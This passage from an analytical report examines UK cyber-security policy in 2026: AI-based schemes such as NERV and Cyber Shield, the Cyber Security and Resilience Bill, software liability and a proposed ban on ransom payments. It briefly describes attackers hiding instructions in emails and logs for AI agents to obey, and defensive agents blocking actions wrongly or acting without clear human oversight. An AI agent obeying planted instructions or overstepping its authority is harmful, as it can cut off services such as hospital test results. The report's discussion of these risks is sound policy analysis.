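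The two largest schemes are new and have no results yet. In the October 2026 budget, the government gave £70 million to a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre at the NCSC, which will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The government also gave £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will defend organisations from inside.

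The NCSC already scans internet-connected devices in Britain and warns their owners about exposed systems. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government has not explained how NERV will differ, and that an NCSC spokesperson declined to comment. NERV might use AI to judge which of a company's weaknesses an attacker could combine, as one of the teams in the pilot did. It would need the company's cooperation to examine anything beyond its internet-facing systems.

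Jacob Krell's objection that finding flaws was never the hard part applies most strongly to NERV. The NCSC can tell a water company about 50 flaws, but it can't make the company fix them or pay for the work. A longer list could do harm if staff spend time on minor flaws and neglect the two that matter. NERV could also create a new target, because a central record of unfixed weaknesses in British power stations and hospitals would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

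The purpose of Cyber Shield has shifted since the government announced it in April. In July the plan was to find flaws in legacy systems and coordinate repairs nationally, according to *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026). By November the first phase was to focus on detecting and blocking attacks. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes it as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". The change makes sense because staff can usually undo a mistaken block more easily than a mistaken repair to an old controller. But beyond catching some attackers, the first phase may do little about the neglected technology Horne spoke about.

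Under the plan, the NCSC will supply a shared platform and threat intelligence. Security companies and open-source developers will build the agents that run inside each organisation. If an agent in one hospital detects a new attack, the platform could warn the others within seconds. Attackers mostly don't share what they learn with rivals, so this would give defenders an advantage.

An agent could block something it shouldn't. If a hospital's agent examined a million events a day and wrongly blocked one in 100,000, it would make ten mistakes a day, one of which might cut off blood-test results. Across 1,000 such organisations, there would be 10,000 mistakes a day. Requiring a person to approve every block would prevent most of them, but it would also remove the speed that agents are meant to provide. Stan points out that the Treasury did not say how far the tools would act without human oversight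 or when they would be ready.

A shared platform could also spread a single mistake to all its users. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and GP surgeries, though no attacker was involved. Another risk is that attackers can hide instructions in the emails and logs that AI agents read, hoping the agents will obey them. The comment flaw in the government's own code worked in a roughly similar way, but through ordinary automation rather than an AI agent.

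The £60 million includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security companies. The government will also explore a regulatory sandbox for testing agentic security tools under a regulator's supervision. A minister defended the spending by saying Britain could not rely entirely on technology built overseas. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June made that worry more concrete. But £25 million won't produce a British frontier model, so British companies will probably build most of their agents on American or Chinese ones.

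Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argues that the two schemes will depend on execution as well as technology. As announced, neither pays operators to replace old equipment. The £130 million is also less than 1% of what the government estimates cyber attacks cost UK organisations each year, so most of the money for better security will have to come from elsewhere.

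### Boards, software makers and the government

Horne put most of the responsibility on the leaders of organisations, who chose to do "tech on the cheap". He is right that many have ignored warnings. But it can be rational for a board to underinvest, because other people suffer much of the harm from an attack.

A hypothetical company could spend £2 million a year to remove a 5% annual chance of a serious attack that would cost it £20 million and everyone else £180 million. The company's expected loss is £1 million a year, so the spending looks like a waste of money to its board. The country's expected loss is £10 million a year, five times the cost of prevention. The ratio between these losses is realistic, since the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the economy nearly ten times what the company reported in direct costs.

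Horne's warning that executives will have to face their investors and customers may persuade some boards that their own loss from an attack would be larger than they think. But it gives them no added reason to prevent harm that falls on others. To get companies to do that, a government has to require security spending, subsidise it or make companies pay for the damage they cause to others.

Water companies can also blame the price limits that Horne described to MPs. The regulator for England and Wales set these in December 2024, and they cover the five years to March 2030, beyond the NCSC's 2028 deadline. The limits allow for some security spending, and companies can move money from other projects. If the regulator allows more spending, households will pay for it.

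Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has put more emphasis on the companies that make the technology. He wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that commercial incentives to adopt them were too weak. The government accepted part of this when its assessment of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mentioned an "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers". A buyer can compare the price and features of two products, but usually can't tell which has fewer flaws. A maker that spends more on security has to charge more for a benefit customers can't see.

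Horne and Whitehouse work for the same organisation, and their arguments are compatible. A maker can fix a mistake once for all its customers. If fixing the mistake before release costs £100,000, and 10,000 customers would otherwise each spend £500 dealing with it, the fix saves them £5 million. But only the water company can decide to take a server off the internet. Liability should ideally fall on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which for old equipment is usually the operator.

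MPs have mostly sided with Whitehouse. In November 2025 the Commons Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, called the lack of liability for software makers one of the most pressing threats to economic and national security. It wanted ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code of practice for software makers legally binding, with penalties, and warned of "a huge increase in the private ownership of public risk". The Commons attached the committee's report *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* to its January 2026 debate on the Bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

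Others in Parliament blame the government. *Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee had criticised the government's preparations by mid-November. It also cites a survey in which 51% of MPs thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber threats and 47% thought it unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. NCC Group, which published the survey, sells security services, and MPs' opinions are weak evidence of how prepared the country is, though they are better evidence that MPs would support stricter laws.

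The evidence about the government's own systems is stronger. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems and did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Ministers cannot easily blame company boards for technical debt while departments have so much of it.

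### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill covers operators and their suppliers but not software developers. Its official purpose is the security of systems used in carrying on "essential activities" (UK Parliament, 2026). The government introduced it in November 2025, and the Commons passed it to the Lords in June 2026 with new duties for data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). As introduced, the Bill would also allow fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

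Fines could change the invented board's calculation. If the company expected a £40 million fine on top of its £20 million loss, its expected annual loss would rise from £1 million to £3 million, and spending £2 million on prevention would save it money. This works only if the regulator would impose the fine, and it may hesitate to take £40 million from a water company that needs the money for pipes.

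The Bill's reporting rules would also require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to tell customers who had probably suffered from an incident, as Business Quarter explains. A hospital that learned of an intruder at its IT supplier could cut the connection before the intruder reached it. But the duty applies after the supplier has sent its full report, for which it has 72 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy test took about 15 hours. If attacks became that fast, suppliers would need to warn customers much sooner than the law requires.

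Customers may not believe the warning either. Exclaimer, which sells email software, surveyed 1,000 UK adults and found that 46% had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A real notice about a break-in may ask people to change their passwords, as phishing emails do. Exclaimer profits from this worry, but it sensibly suggests that suppliers agree a trusted channel with customers beforehand, which would cost little.

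Parliament and ministers have disagreed over what else the bill should include. In June the Commons rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would still let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Peers also debated making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Personal liability would get executives' attention faster than a fine that shareholders pay, but it would also give them a reason to hide an incident.

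AI came into the Bill late. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats, and promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later, the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government will set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

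That amendment could help settle whether the NCSC's forecast has come true, if the government uses it to collect evidence of AI's role in each attack and publishes some of that evidence. The Bill was still going between the two Houses in early December.

### Making software companies liable

The government promised in the October budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin calls it the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. Ministers have not said which department will lead the consultation or whether customers could sue. They could instead give software makers legal duties that a regulator enforces, perhaps by widening a law that has set basic security requirements for consumer smart devices since 2024.

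Responsibility inside government is already confusing. The business department sponsors a separate review of product liability, while the culture department now leads on national cyber security. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber minister, holds a post in both departments.

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is carrying out that review. Its consultation, which closes on 14 January 2027, proposes that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 should treat software and AI systems as products. The change would be of limited use to infrastructure companies, because the Act covers death, injury and damage to private property but not a business's lost income. A patient harmed after a software failure might have a claim under the reformed law, but a water company that had spent £5 million recovering from ransomware would not.

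The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such measures and argues that they would stifle innovation. A small company might avoid selling to hospitals if one mistake could bankrupt it, and open-source developers who give their work away can't be expected to cover the losses of everyone who uses it. All complex software has flaws, so a law that punished every flaw would punish everyone who makes it. American proposals stalled for years over what standard of care a software maker should have to meet.

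A narrower rule would avoid much of this objection. It could make companies liable for specific failures, such as not fixing a serious flaw within a set time or not requiring customers to change a default password. The European Union has gone some way towards this. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and most of the duties begin in December 2027. Other EU rules extend strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence, to defects such as missing security updates. Companies that sell in Europe will have to meet these standards anyway, so similar British rules would add much less to their costs than the lobbyists suggest. The American government may still object, because most of the largest companies affected are American.

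Liability is unlikely to make the equipment that worried Horne much safer. A consultation in 2027 might lead to a law a year or two later, and it would mainly affect new products. The maker of the 2012 server could argue strongly that the water company should have replaced it. Better incentives for software makers could prevent new technical debt from building up in the 2030s, but operators and the government will have to pay to fix most of what already exists.

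### Banning ransom payments

The Home Office has proposed banning public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms, to make attacks on infrastructure less profitable. In July 2025 it said nearly three-quarters of respondents to its consultation supported the ban. Other victims would have to tell the government before they paid, so that officials could advise them and warn them if the payment might break sanctions. The proposal is separate from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and needs its own legislation.

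The case for banning ransom payments is that each one helps fund the next attack. A hospital that pays may recover sooner, but it makes other hospitals more attractive to criminals. A ban is a way to make all hospitals refuse, which would give gangs less reason to attack any of them.

Companies worry about how a ban on ransom payments would affect victims that can't recover without paying. A water company whose backups had failed might go weeks without its billing and scheduling systems, and a hospital might have to choose between breaking the law and letting patients come to harm. An exemption for emergencies would help, but gangs could then try to cause emergencies that qualify. Some victims might also pay secretly through an intermediary, so the NCSC would learn less about attacks. The government replies that victims would get expert support, which helps with investigation and recovery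 but can't recreate files that have no backup.

Florida and North Carolina have banned public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022, but gangs have still attacked them. In 2024 a group called RansomHub stole data from Florida's health department and published it after the state did not pay. One case can't show whether the ban has reduced attacks.

AI could make a ban less effective. If an attack costs a gang £5,000 and the ransom is £500,000, the gang breaks even when one victim in 100 pays. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to £500, the gang breaks even at one in 1,000, so almost every victim would have to obey the ban to make attacks unprofitable. A gang that is short of skilled people has to choose its victims, and a ban gives it a reason to choose a furniture shop over a hospital, but with enough cheap AI agents it could attack both.

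The ban would also leave the public sector's old systems in place. Paying to replace them is a matter for departments' budgets and the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government intended to succeed its 2022 cyber strategy. The plan is policy, not law, so it can't oblige private companies to replace anything. But it can commit ministers to dates and money for replacing the legacy systems they run, including some in hospitals and central departments. Attacks on those organisations would count towards the NCSC's forecast.
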